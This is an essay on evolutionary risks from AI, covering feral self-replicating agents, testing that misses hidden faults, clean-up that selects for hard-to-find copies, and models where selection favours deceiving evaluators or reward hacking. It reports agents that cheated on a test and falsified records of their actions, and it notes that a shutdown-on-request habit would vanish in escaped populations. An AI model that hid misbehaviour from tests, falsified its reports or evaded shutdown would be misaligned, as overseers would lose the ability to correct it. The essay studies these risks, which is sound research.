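Chess programs are a poor guide to AI agents, though, because a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes code and uses the internet may have skills that work equally well against its own restraints. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking a test of their ability to find weaknesses in computer systems. For systems like these, r is unlikely to be zero.

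That incident doesn't show that the agents wanted power. Boudry writes mainly about what AI systems are inclined to do, while Müller and his co-authors also worry about what they are able to do, which explains some of their disagreement. A highly capable system with no inclination to escape may be perfectly manageable, but only as long as it doesn't develop one, whereas a sheep is manageable whatever it wants.

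The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) thinks large language models have no motive to mislead or exterminate anyone. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he traces values to the need of living things to keep themselves going. An animal that instinctively spits out a bitter berry avoids poison, and natural selection produced that reaction by eliminating animals that lacked it. Heylighen thinks it produced the drives for survival and dominance in the same way. Large language models have no such history. They produce text for other people's purposes and take their goals from users' prompts.

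If he is right, selection by people should produce systems that please people. Boudry thinks it has, and describes current models as helpful and obedient to the point of being "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic", meaning that they flatter users and agree too readily. Sycophancy is a more plausible result of today's selection than power-seeking, because companies compete for users' approval and users tend to like agreement.

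But taking goals from people is a weak safeguard. The agents in the July incident were working on a test that people had given them, and some of them cheated on it. A replicator also doesn't need motives to do harm. The HUN-REN article gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects although it has no mind. Heylighen's theory also implies that if AI systems had to keep themselves running and compete to reproduce, selection could give them the drives they now lack. His paper is therefore good support for Boudry's view of the breeder scenario, but it gives no reason to worry less about the ecosystem scenario.

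### What testing can miss

Breeders can select against dangerous behaviour only if they can detect it. Müller and colleagues argue in their July 2026 reply to Boudry that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their "phenotype", meaning what the systems do in tests. They add that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

Testing before release can miss rare failures that will occur often once a system is widely used. If a system fails in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Testers would need about three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A popular system might perform ten million tasks a day, so it would fail in this way about ten times on its first day in use.

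Testers can do better than this by looking for situations where failure is likely, or by examining a model's internal workings, one of the safeguards Hendrycks proposes. So the reply's claim that evaluation will remain "inevitably" phenotypic is not certain. But nobody can yet tell from a large model's weights everything it might do.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy to argue that fierce competition need not produce dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because investigators learn from each crash and regulators can ground a type of aircraft. Learning from accidents works because aircraft do not reproduce. If an AI system that could reproduce escaped even once, people might not be able to contain it while they learned from the accident.

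Testing can also select for faults that tests don't find. *African swine fever control in the context of endemic persistence* describes farms in Vietnam that removed only visibly sick pigs, often without laboratory tests. Strains that cause severe illness lose their hosts early, while strains with mild or unusual symptoms can keep spreading in the herd, so control based on symptoms may favour viruses that are harder to spot.

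The same thing could happen to AI systems if developers removed every version they caught misbehaving. Suppose 1 per cent of versions misbehave openly and 0.1 per cent misbehave only when nobody is checking, and a round of testing catches 95 per cent of the first kind but only 5 per cent of the second. One round reduces open misbehaviour to about 0.05 per cent and leaves hidden misbehaviour at about 0.095 per cent. There are far fewer bad versions after the test, but most of them are now the hidden kind.

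In the 2025 paper, Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI system might work out what its breeders want and hide its true motives. They reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. The pig virus bears on this argument because it has no motives to hide, yet mild strains can still spread. Boudry has since accepted that blind evolution can produce deception without intention.

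Boudry doubts that this is happening to AI systems. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to leave more successors than honest ones over many generations, and he notes that companies retrain models when they find deception in them. He thinks most apparent deception occurs because models learned from human writing and continue whatever story they are given. That doesn't easily explain the agents that falsified records of their actions in July, since the falsification helped them cheat. Still, Boudry is right that nobody has shown deceptive AI systems evolving this way. He also cites Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on alignment tests. That is somewhat encouraging, but alignment scores are subject to Goodhart's law, which Heylighen discusses and which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target.

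### Control that selects for escape

Both sides agree that an ecosystem scenario would be dangerous, partly because attempts to end it would favour the systems best able to survive those attempts. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this with antibiotics. Unless a control is completely effective, the organisms that can withstand it survive and multiply with fewer competitors.

In 2016, Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and their colleagues filmed the bacterium *E. coli* evolving resistance to an antibiotic. They built a plate 120 centimetres long and divided it into bands, with no antibiotic in the bands at the two ends. The next bands in contained about three times the dose that normally stops the bacteria from growing. The dose then rose tenfold with each band, reaching about 3,000 times that dose in the middle. At the edge of each new band, the bacteria stopped until a mutant appeared that could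 grow there, and its descendants then filled the band. The bacteria reached the middle in less than two weeks.

Outside the laboratory, more than 2.8 million resistant infections occur each year in the United States, and more than 35,000 people die from them, according to US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures reported by Scientific American.

When Baym's group put the highest dose of antibiotic directly next to a band with none, the bacteria could not cross, because they needed the intermediate doses to build up resistance in stages. A control that is strong from the start can therefore work where one that tightens gradually fails. But it can backfire if resistant organisms already exist. *Quantitative logics for directed evolution of an asexual population* explains that a strong antibiotic removes the competitors of the few resistant survivors, which makes it easier for them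 to establish themselves.

A larger population is more likely to contain a resistant variant. Suppose a billion copies of a program are running out of control and one in a million can hide from clean-up software. Each clean-up removes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of those that can hide. If the program makes no new copies in the meantime, three clean-ups leave about one ordinary copy and 125 that can hide. Any new outbreak would then begin with the copies that are hardest to find. If people had acted when there were only a thousand copies, the chance that any of them could hide would have been about one in a thousand.

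Engineers who design bacteria for use in soil face the same problem. They can add a "kill switch", a set of genes that destroys the bacterium in certain conditions, but a mutation may disable it. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* warns that if a single gene controls the switch, mutants that escape it will almost certainly appear in a population large enough to treat a field. If the switch failed in one bacterium in a million, about a thousand in a billion would escape. Two independent switches with that failure rate would both fail in only one bacterium in a trillion. Combining safeguards on AI systems could reduce the risk in the same way, but only if the safeguards were independent. An agent that obtained an administrator's password might be able to turn off several at once.

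A gentler method is to stop organisms from doing harm without killing them. *Coexist or eliminate?* discusses antibodies that block bacterial toxins or prevent bacteria from attaching to the gut. Because bacteria can survive the treatment, resistance gives them less of an advantage and may evolve more slowly. Some bacteria can still evade the antibodies by switching their surface structures on and off. For AI, an equivalent method might make stolen computing power or money useless to an escaped agent, as well as finding and deleting its copies.

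Müller and his co-authors conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be central, "absolute and complete". That would be enough, but eradication does not always require perfect control. If each copy would otherwise leave R new copies, people can make the population shrink by preventing more than a fraction 1 − 1/R of them, which is 80 per cent when R is 5. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. It helped that smallpox infected only people, that its symptoms were obvious, and that no strain evolved to evade the vaccine. An escaped AI system might have none of these weaknesses. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) also points out that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated.

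Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose, and that they would be very hard to eradicate completely. But he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. He thinks an escaped system would threaten humanity's existence only if it improved so fast that it won before anyone could respond.

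Security companies have repeatedly found and blocked new malware, which is encouraging. But this is weaker evidence that defences would hold against programs that evolve on their own, because defenders have mainly competed with human programmers. A stalemate can also be harmful, as the deaths from resistant infections show. Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but biologists have found exceptions where a parasite has a second host to live in.

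A reader who commented on his essay added another reason for optimism. Feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into them, and even after generations on their own they are less hostile to people than wolves are. An escaped AI system would similarly start with the habits its developers had trained into it. How long it kept them would depend on whether they reduced its chances of making copies. Politeness might not reduce those chances, but a habit of shutting down on request would, so that habit would quickly disappear from the population.

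### How to act without knowing

The two sides disagree over definitions but agree on a good deal. Boudry says that self-replicating AI agents in the wild should probably be banned outright, and he supports the safety measures that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose against them. Neither side claims that today's AI systems already reproduce and evolve beyond human control. They differ over how close we are to such a dangerous Darwinian regime, and in his letter to PNAS, Boudry called the original paper's assessment "overstated".

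The reply cites the self-copying experiments, which show that one barrier is falling, but not that a population of copies could survive people's attempts to stop it. It also cites the "converging 'intuition'" of Hendrycks and the paper's authors that governments should act immediately. This is weak evidence because they know one another's arguments, and it fits poorly with the title, which says the threat is too grave to be left to intuition.

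Part of the disagreement about timing was a misunderstanding. The original paper warned of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas humans have always controlled AI systems. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases reach people, and that governments could have regulated those routes more strictly.

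Their main argument for acting now is the precautionary principle. They quote the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration by arguing that, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

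A rule based only on the worst outcome doesn't help people decide how much to give up for a precaution, or what to do when the precaution is itself dangerous. Absolute central control of AI reproduction would end the open sharing of models, which many researchers use to study AI and defend against it. It would also give whoever ran it great power over everyone else. If feral systems did appear, people without access to capable models would find it harder to fight them.

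The version in the Rio Declaration is easier to defend. A ban on releasing agents that can both copy themselves and obtain their own computing power would block few legitimate uses. It would also be easy to lift if the danger turned out to be small, whereas nobody could be sure of recalling a population that had escaped human control. The case for this ban is the same whether an ecosystem scenario is two years away or 50, but that timing matters to the case for controlling all copying of AI models and to the "evolvability" threshold that Rana and Singh want regulators to set before they impose such controls.

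## What mathematical models predict when AI systems produce their successors

People can decide which AI systems to copy and still leave the design of each new version to the systems themselves. Two papers from 2026 use mathematical models to work out what selection might then favour. One models AI systems that design their own successors, and the other models populations of people and AI systems that affect each other's growth. Both papers derive their results from assumptions, not from observations of AI systems evolving, so the results apply to real systems only as far as the assumptions do.

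### Selection and design in one equation

A population can change because some members leave more offspring than others, or because offspring differ from their parents. In 1970, George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that separates the two. For any trait z that has a numerical value,

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

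Here w is relative fitness, the number of offspring an individual leaves divided by the population's average, and Δz is the difference in the trait between those offspring and their parent. The first term, the covariance of fitness and the trait, measures selection and is the same quantity as S in the breeders' formula. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term is the average change from parent to offspring, weighted by the number of offspring each parent leaves.

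Suppose that half of the AI systems in a population leave 1 copy per round and half leave 1.5, so average fitness is 1.25. If every copy is exactly like its parent, the second term is zero. In the next round, the fitter systems make up 1.5 / (1 + 1.5), or 60 per cent, of the population, and average fitness is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.30. The rise of 0.05 equals the variance in fitness (0.0625) divided by the average (1.25).

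This is a case of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher named in 1930. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall. Average fitness reaches 1.49 after ten rounds, and it never passes 1.5 because exact copying produces nothing better. Only inherited differences count towards the rise, as *The Price Equation Program* explains. If half of the variance came from luck, such as winning a large customer, average fitness would rise by 0.025 in the first round.

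If each system designs a successor whose fitness is 0.1 lower than its own, average fitness falls from 1.25 to 1.20, even though selection is as strong as before.

In genetics, the second term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness. In culture, it can be larger. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Singers of complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot some of the surprising notes and replaced them with more obvious ones. The songs became simpler even though selection favoured complicated ones. Similarly, a company that always let its most cautious AI systems design the next ones might still end up with less cautious systems, if the new systems were consistently less cautious than their designers.

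Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have likened it to the footballers' joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. But predictions about AI systems also require an account of what successors they would produce.

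### A tree of designs

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, represents possible AI programs as an endlessly branching tree in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of its possible successors, and no line of descent returns to an earlier design. DNA mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, whereas one round of self-design could change almost everything about a program.

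In this scenario, people are like breeders whose animals design their own young. People can't choose what a program designs, but they choose how much computing power its successors get, and that amount is the program's fitness.

Fitness does not always rise in this model. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself, so people have nothing better to choose. Harris accepts that this seems odd, but notes that a temporarily worse design may be needed to reach a better one.

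Long-run success depends on what he calls the lineage exponent. If a lineage starts with one unit of a program and Z(s) is the total amount of its descendants after s rounds, the lineage exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. This is the lineage's average growth factor per round. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. A is far ahead after one round, but B's lineage overtakes A's after seven, and its lead keeps growing. Testers would therefore learn little about a system's lineage from how well the system works today unless they also examined the successors it designs.

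A program's exponent can't be lower than that of any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its own. When all the exponents exist, evolution can therefore only filter out branches whose exponents have dropped below that of the first program. Such a branch may do well for a while, but its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing.

Harris then looks for conditions that would force fitness to rise. It isn't enough for every program to have some minimum chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. If that chance is 5 per cent and the highest fitness any program can reach is 2, the condition guarantees only a long-run growth factor of at least 0.1 (0.05 × 2), so the population could still shrink.

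Under a stronger condition, which he calls locking, every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which only copies itself and never designs anything new. If fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that the programs can reach.

Suppose again that the limit is 2 and that 5 per cent of each program's offspring are locked copies. A locked program with a fitness of 2 doubles every round. An unlocked program with the same fitness has some locked offspring, so its unlocked line grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per round. Over 50 rounds, the locked line grows 13 times as much as the unlocked one. Locking preserves good designs, but the programs that take over no longer improve themselves.

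High average fitness does not guarantee safety either, because a single bad system among millions might cause a catastrophe. Without an upper limit on fitness, large numbers of very unfit programs can keep reappearing even under locking.

### Selection for capability and deception

Harris considers a case in which people decide which systems get computing power, and a system can impress them by being capable or by deceiving them. He assumes that the contributions of capability and deception to fitness add up, and that a system's honesty doesn't affect how capable its successors are. Under locking, and if fitness has an upper limit, the population then evolves towards the maximum of both contributions, because total fitness can reach its maximum only if each contribution does.

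A small example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that capability contributes either 1.0 or 1.5 to a system's fitness, deception adds 0.3, and every system copies itself exactly. The four kinds of system (higher or lower capability, with or without deception) start out equally common.

| Kind of system | Fitness | Share at start | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
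| Less capable, honest | 1.0 | 25% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Less capable, deceptive | 1.3 | 25% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| More capable, honest | 1.5 | 25% | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| More capable, deceptive | 1.8 | 25% | 83.1% | 97.3% |

At first, evaluators would have good reason to be pleased, because the less capable systems disappear and the average system actually becomes more useful. Deception here includes anything that leads people to overrate a system.

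Like the success of Hendrycks's unscrupulous agents, this result depends on weak enforcement. If evaluators catch and delete a fraction q of the deceptive systems in each round, the capable deceivers' fitness falls to 1.8 × (1 − q). This is lower than their honest rivals' fitness of 1.5 when q is more than one in six. The theorem doesn't establish how often real evaluators would catch deception.

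### Would objective tests help?

Harris tentatively suggests that people allocate computing power by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than by their own judgments of the systems. A system would then gain nothing by flattering or misleading a human evaluator.

That would remove one reward for deception, but the same mathematics applies to any fault in the test. If the ability to raise a score by exploiting an error in the scoring program adds to fitness as deception did, selection will maximise it too. Harris concedes that systems might still exploit the test, which is known as reward hacking, but argues that such a test wouldn't specifically favour deceiving people.

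The distinction may be hard to maintain. In the July 2026 incident, a computer system graded the agents that falsified their records, but those records would also have misled any person who relied on them.

Another of his theorems shows that, under locking and limited fitness, the population's average usefulness approaches that of systems with the highest possible fitness, provided that usefulness has limits and varies smoothly with fitness. This is a problem if the test is a poor proxy for usefulness. Suppose that systems scoring 80 on a test complete 70 per cent of real jobs, but the only way to score 100 is to exploit the test, and systems that do so complete 40 per cent. Selection will then favour the systems that score 100, and the average share of jobs completed will approach 40 per cent. An objective test is therefore a good remedy where the score closely matches the goal, as when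 a program checks a mathematical proof, but a much weaker one for goals that are hard to score, such as avoiding harm to bystanders.

### When helping people pays

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Andrew Lo, a financial economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao test that idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). They model two populations that affect each other's growth, as Koonin and his colleagues did for protocells and replicators.

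The AI population consists of lineages, which are groups of systems that share a model or a training recipe. In each round, a system either spends all its resources on replicating itself or gives up a fraction c of them to benefit people. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned. The heritable trait is the aligned share, the fraction of a lineage's systems that make this choice.

Dependence favours alignment only if people give more support to the systems that helped them. If helpful systems make people richer, and people then support all AI systems equally, lineages that didn't help benefit just as much without the burden of helping.

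They get the chance when something goes wrong. In each round there is a probability p of a failure that hits every system in a lineage at once, such as a fault in the weights they share. People then restore an aligned system with probability s and any other system with probability 1 − s. This makes s the accuracy of their targeting, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, and h is its ability to do so as a fraction of what people could provide. The aligned share that grows fastest in the long run is

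p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is more than 1.

Alignment works like insurance here. Suppose that failures occur in 5 per cent of rounds, helping people uses 10 per cent of a system's resources, targeting is perfect and the lineage can't restore itself. The best aligned share is then 0.05 / 0.10, or one half. A lineage that never helped people would grow faster between failures but die out at the first one, while a fully aligned lineage would be safe but give up 10 per cent of its resources in every normal round. After 100 rounds, the half-aligned lineage is typically about five times as large as the fully aligned one.

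With the same costs and failure rate, the optimal aligned share drops to 38 per cent if targeting is 90 per cent accurate, and to zero if accuracy is 74 per cent or less. Insurance is worth less when failures are rarer, so at a failure rate of 2 per cent the optimal share is zero once accuracy falls to about 86 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the systems in a lineage act independently, so some can help while others don't. But copies of one model may behave alike. Lo and Zhao show that if all the systems do the same thing in each round, selection favours either full alignment or none. In the 5 per cent example, this raises the threshold from 74 to 88 per cent, but above that threshold every system helps.

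People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, for instance with computing power or money. Selection favours full alignment if (2s − 1) × B is at least c, where s is the accuracy of targeting, B is the reward and c is the output a system loses by helping, with B and c as fractions of its normal output. If targeting is 90 per cent accurate and helping reduces a system's output by 10 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. This is the paper's most encouraging result because it doesn't depend on failures or on how well AI systems can restore themselves.

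### How the incentive can disappear

Without such rewards, the incentive to help people weakens as AI systems become better at restoring themselves. If the failure rate is 2 per cent and helping people puts a lineage at a 10 per cent disadvantage, the incentive disappears once the systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, however accurate the targeting. The change can be abrupt if a lineage has to use its own resources to develop its means of recovery. Selection favours giving up alignment entirely as soon as a unit of resources provides more protection when used for recovery than when used to help people.

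Growth in the AI population can have the same effect, even if the technology doesn't change. If people have a fixed capacity to restore systems, each system gets less help on average as the population grows, so alignment becomes less worthwhile.

People may also stop targeting, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort while the benefits may go to everyone. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a heritable habit, so if the benefits are fully shared, people who check leave fewer descendants than those who don't, and the habit dies out. If those who check get enough of the benefit themselves, the habit can spread, but only once enough people have it. This is the least convincing part of the model, because a government can pay inspectors out of taxes whether or not they have many children. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the model leaves out complex institutions.

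Punishing systems that don't help people can fail if the penalty is too weak or too harsh. In one example, the evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of systems, helping people reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, and pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent but always fools the evaluators. A penalty that removes less than about 12 per cent of a system's offspring is too weak to make helping worthwhile. One that removes more than about 56 per cent favours pretending, because the evaluators sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake but never penalise pretenders. Halving the error rate to 5 per cent removes the upper limit in this example, so improving evaluation helps more here than increasing the penalty.

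Lo and Zhao also calculate how quickly the helpful habits that developers bred into AI systems would decline after people lose control over which systems replicate. In one example, people no longer favour helpful systems, helping reduces a system's replication by 5 per cent per AI generation, failures are rare, and there are 50 AI generations to a human one. The ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones then falls to about 8 per cent of its former value within one human generation.

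### When people survive

Selection can favour some alignment and still leave too little of it for people. In the model, aligned activity increases human population growth, other AI activity reduces it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity and β₋ the harm of the rest, and the influence of AI can grow without limit, people need an aligned share of more than

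β₋ / (β₊ + β₋).

If the benefit is twice the harm, this is one third. The table gives the targeting accuracy needed at a 5 per cent failure rate, assuming a 10 per cent cost and no rewards in normal times.

| | AI can't restore itself | AI restores itself a tenth as well as people can |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above which selection favours any alignment | 74% | 79% |
| Accuracy above which the aligned share exceeds one third | 87% | 94% |

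Suppose AI can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, and can outgrow the human population without human help. If accuracy is above 94 per cent, both populations grow indefinitely. If it is between 79 and 94 per cent, some AI systems keep helping people, but the human population eventually dies out.

In this model, AI that can't restore itself at all can't drive people to extinction, provided that people's ability to restore it shrinks as their numbers fall and its influence on them has an upper limit. As people become rarer, each failure destroys more of the AI population, so the harm declines and people can recover. Epidemics fade for a similar reason when hosts become scarce. Self-restoration can let AI persist as people decline, just as a second host can let a parasite persist when its first host becomes scarce. Self-restoration is less demanding than Blackmore's self-replication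 threshold, since it requires only that enough systems recover from failures without people.

Chance can also decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations, a larger human population could restore AI more effectively, which strengthened the incentive to help people. All the runs began in the same state, but alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations in only 52 per cent of them. One successful run had five failures in the first human generation, while an unsuccessful run had only one. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI until alignment could catch up.

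Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the failure rate, costs and other quantities. Alignment exceeded the required level in 2.4 per cent of them, or 36.4 per cent when people gave rewards of 20 per cent in normal times. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether people reward helpful systems routinely or only rescue them after failures. These figures are not probabilities of human survival, because nobody knows the real values and the ranges were only illustrative.

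### What the two models assume and leave out

| | Harris | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| How successors differ from their parents | Systems can design something entirely new | Successors inherit the same tendency to help people |
| Who controls copying | People, by allocating computing power | People in part, but AI may come to grow without them |
| What favours useful behaviour | A measure of fitness that matches usefulness | People who accurately restore or reward helpful systems |
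| Size of the human population | Left out | Depends partly on how AI behaves |

Both models depend on measuring helpfulness accurately, and neither explains how to do it. They seem to disagree about human judgement. Harris wants to take it out of the process because systems can evolve to deceive it, while in Lo and Zhao's model, accurate human judgement makes it worthwhile for systems to help people. The two approaches could be combined if an automated test could identify helpful systems reliably, since people could then use it to decide which ones to restore.

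Neither model allows AI systems to exchange parts, although developers already merge AI models and borrow adapters. These exchanges could spread a useful safeguard between lineages as easily as a harmful trick. Both models also leave out AI systems that plan together or work out what selection favours and act on it. Finally, both assume populations are large enough for averages to hold within each round, but only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and one company's decision could end a lineage.

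Neither model includes deliberate reform, the omission that matters most for Blackmore's fourth premise. In Harris's model, the rule that assigns computing power never changes. Lo and Zhao let human responses evolve through differences in reproduction and consider what would happen if people improved their targeting at some later date, but nobody in their model decides to improve it after seeing the results. Real people can withdraw a faulty test or close a company once they notice the damage. Their chances of success would depend on how soon they noticed it, which neither model calculates.

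## Whether civilisations elsewhere could have failed at this step

Earth has only one species that could create a machine replicator, and the outcome is still unclear. If other planets went through the same transition long ago, their history would be useful evidence. Blackmore suggests that the dangers of new replicators "might explain why we have not yet heard" from anyone else. But the silence has many possible causes, and machines that outlived their creators might be easier to notice than the creators were.

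### The Fermi question and the Great Filter

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch where everybody was. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument others later built on his question. Even slow spacecraft could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. A species that travelled between the stars would therefore have had plenty of time to reach Earth, yet nobody has found any trace of one.

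Astronomers have also not detected signals or other signs of technology from space. This is a separate question, and Mills and colleagues report that most scientists who search for such signs aren't puzzled by their absence, because they have searched so little of what there is to search.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the absence of alien visitors shows that something stops nearly every planet from producing them. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads through space, including the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, sex and big-brained animals that use tools. Humanity has reached the eighth. A civilisation from any of about a billion trillion stars could have reached us or become visible by now, but apparently none has completed the ninth step. At least one step must therefore be far less likely than it looks. Hanson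 uses "Great Filter" to mean whatever makes the combined odds so low.

If the unlikely step was the origin of life, we are already past it, but if all the early steps were easy, something ahead of us must stop almost every civilisation. Hanson therefore considers signs of life elsewhere bad news. For example, if life had begun independently on Mars, its origin would have to be fairly easy, and more of the filter would have to come later.

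Hanson suspects most of the Great Filter lies in our past. He counts roughly nine difficult biological steps, plus getting the right planet and avoiding self-destruction. If an average of one case in a hundred passed each of these eleven hurdles, only one in 10²² would pass them all, which is enough to explain why we see no other civilisations.

### Blackmore's equation

In 1961, the astrophysicist Frank Drake proposed an equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that could communicate with us:

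N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Frank Drake multiplied the rate at which suitable stars form (R*) by the fraction with planets (fp) and the number of habitable planets around each of those stars (ne). The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life (fl), the fraction of those that develop intelligence (fi), and the fraction of those that develop technology (fc). The last term (L) is the number of years a technological civilisation lasts.

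Blackmore thinks this puts the emphasis in the wrong place, because in her view intelligence results from a second replicator. Her replacement is

N = n × fR1 × fR2 × fR3 × L,

where

- n is the number of planets in the galaxy;
- fR1 is the fraction of them on which a first replicator, such as genes, survives;
- fR2 is the fraction of those on which a second replicator, such as culture, survives;
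- fR3 is the fraction of those on which a third replicator survives;
- L is the fraction of a planet's life for which the third replicator persists.

Her L is a fraction of the planet's lifetime, unlike Drake's. If machine information lasts 10 million years on a planet that exists for 10 billion, L is one in a thousand. The table uses that value, a round figure for the number of planets, and invented values for everything else.

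| | All steps fairly easy | Third replicator nearly always fails | Life is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| fR1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| fR2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| fR3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 |
| L | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| N | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first set of values gives a galaxy full of civilisations, and either of the others gives about one civilisation for every 20 galaxies like ours. The last two columns give the same N although the third replicator is deadly in one and fairly safe in the other, so we couldn't tell which was true even from an exact count of civilisations. Blackmore writes that "we have no idea how to assess the values" of the three fractions and L, and she offers the equation only as a way of thinking about the possibilities.

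The equation also measures danger poorly. A replicator can be missing from a planet because it died out or because it never started. On Earth, many animals learn from one another, but only humans have developed complex, cumulative culture, so fR2 might be low simply because culture rarely starts.

fR3 has a different problem, since it counts planets where the third replicator survives, whatever happens to its creators. A planet whose machines had killed everyone and carried on by themselves would count as a success. A high value of N would therefore be no comfort to people worried about machines.

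Blackmore also assumes that a planet needs a third replicator before it can send information into space. But astronomers sent a radio message from Arecibo towards a star cluster in 1974, when people still did nearly all the varying and selecting of information. By the test she set in 2009, the third replicator had not yet arrived. Her equation could therefore leave out civilisations that have radio but no machine replicator.

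### What a silent sky could show

In two of Blackmore's six outcomes, the third replicator dies out along with its hosts. It can survive in the other four, and in one of those, machine cultures spread to other planets. Blackmore writes that such colonisation "ought to be visible by its effects", and suggests that we may see none because new replicators are dangerous.

That explanation works only if the machines are in danger too. Machines that outlived their creators would already be able to copy themselves, and the same abilities would suit them to space, where they would need no air or food. Hanson thinks self-copying machines weighing less than a kilogram could be travelling between stars within a few centuries.

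He also gives an evolutionary reason to expect the machines to spread. If they vary and a few settle in unused places, the descendants of those few will eventually outnumber the machines that stayed at home. Blackmore relies on the same reasoning when she says that replicators multiply whenever conditions allow. Her account of machine replicators therefore makes it harder to explain why the survivors would all stay on one planet.

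*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) argues that a powerful AI would tend to expand and acquire resources unless its designers had taken care to prevent this. Even if most species did not want an empire, their accidents with AI could be among the largest things anyone could observe in the universe.

To explain the silence, the failure would also have to come early. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that a filter striking after a civilisation had developed self-replicating probes would not do so, since the probes could carry on. Hanson makes a similar point about ecological collapse, which would have to happen before machine intelligence freed a civilisation from its biology.

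A silent sky is therefore at most evidence for failures that destroy the machines too, and only if such failures are almost universal. If a million civilisations had reached this stage and 99 per cent had perished, 10,000 would remain. If there have been many civilisations, silence is evidence against machines replacing their creators and flourishing, because that should have happened somewhere and we should have noticed it.

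### Garrett's estimate

The astronomer Michael Garrett makes the best-developed recent case that AI is the filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024). He suggests that technological civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years. Superintelligent AI may be a few decades away, he reasons, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. If every civilisation develops the two in that order, AI arrives while everyone still lives on one planet and a single disaster can kill them all.

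Garrett then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. The three astronomical terms multiply to about 0.1, and on optimistic assumptions the three terms for life, intelligence and technology multiply to another 0.1. The number of civilisations in the galaxy at any time is then N = 0.01 × L, where L is their lifetime in years, so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives only one or two. It would not be surprising if astronomers had missed so few.

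This shows that a short lifetime is compatible with the silence, but the silence isn't evidence for it. Garrett points out that biologists often prefer much lower values for the second group of terms. If that group's value were one in ten million instead of one in ten, civilisations could last a million years and N would still be only 0.01. The figure of 100 to 200 years comes from forecasts about one species, and Garrett extends it to all the others.

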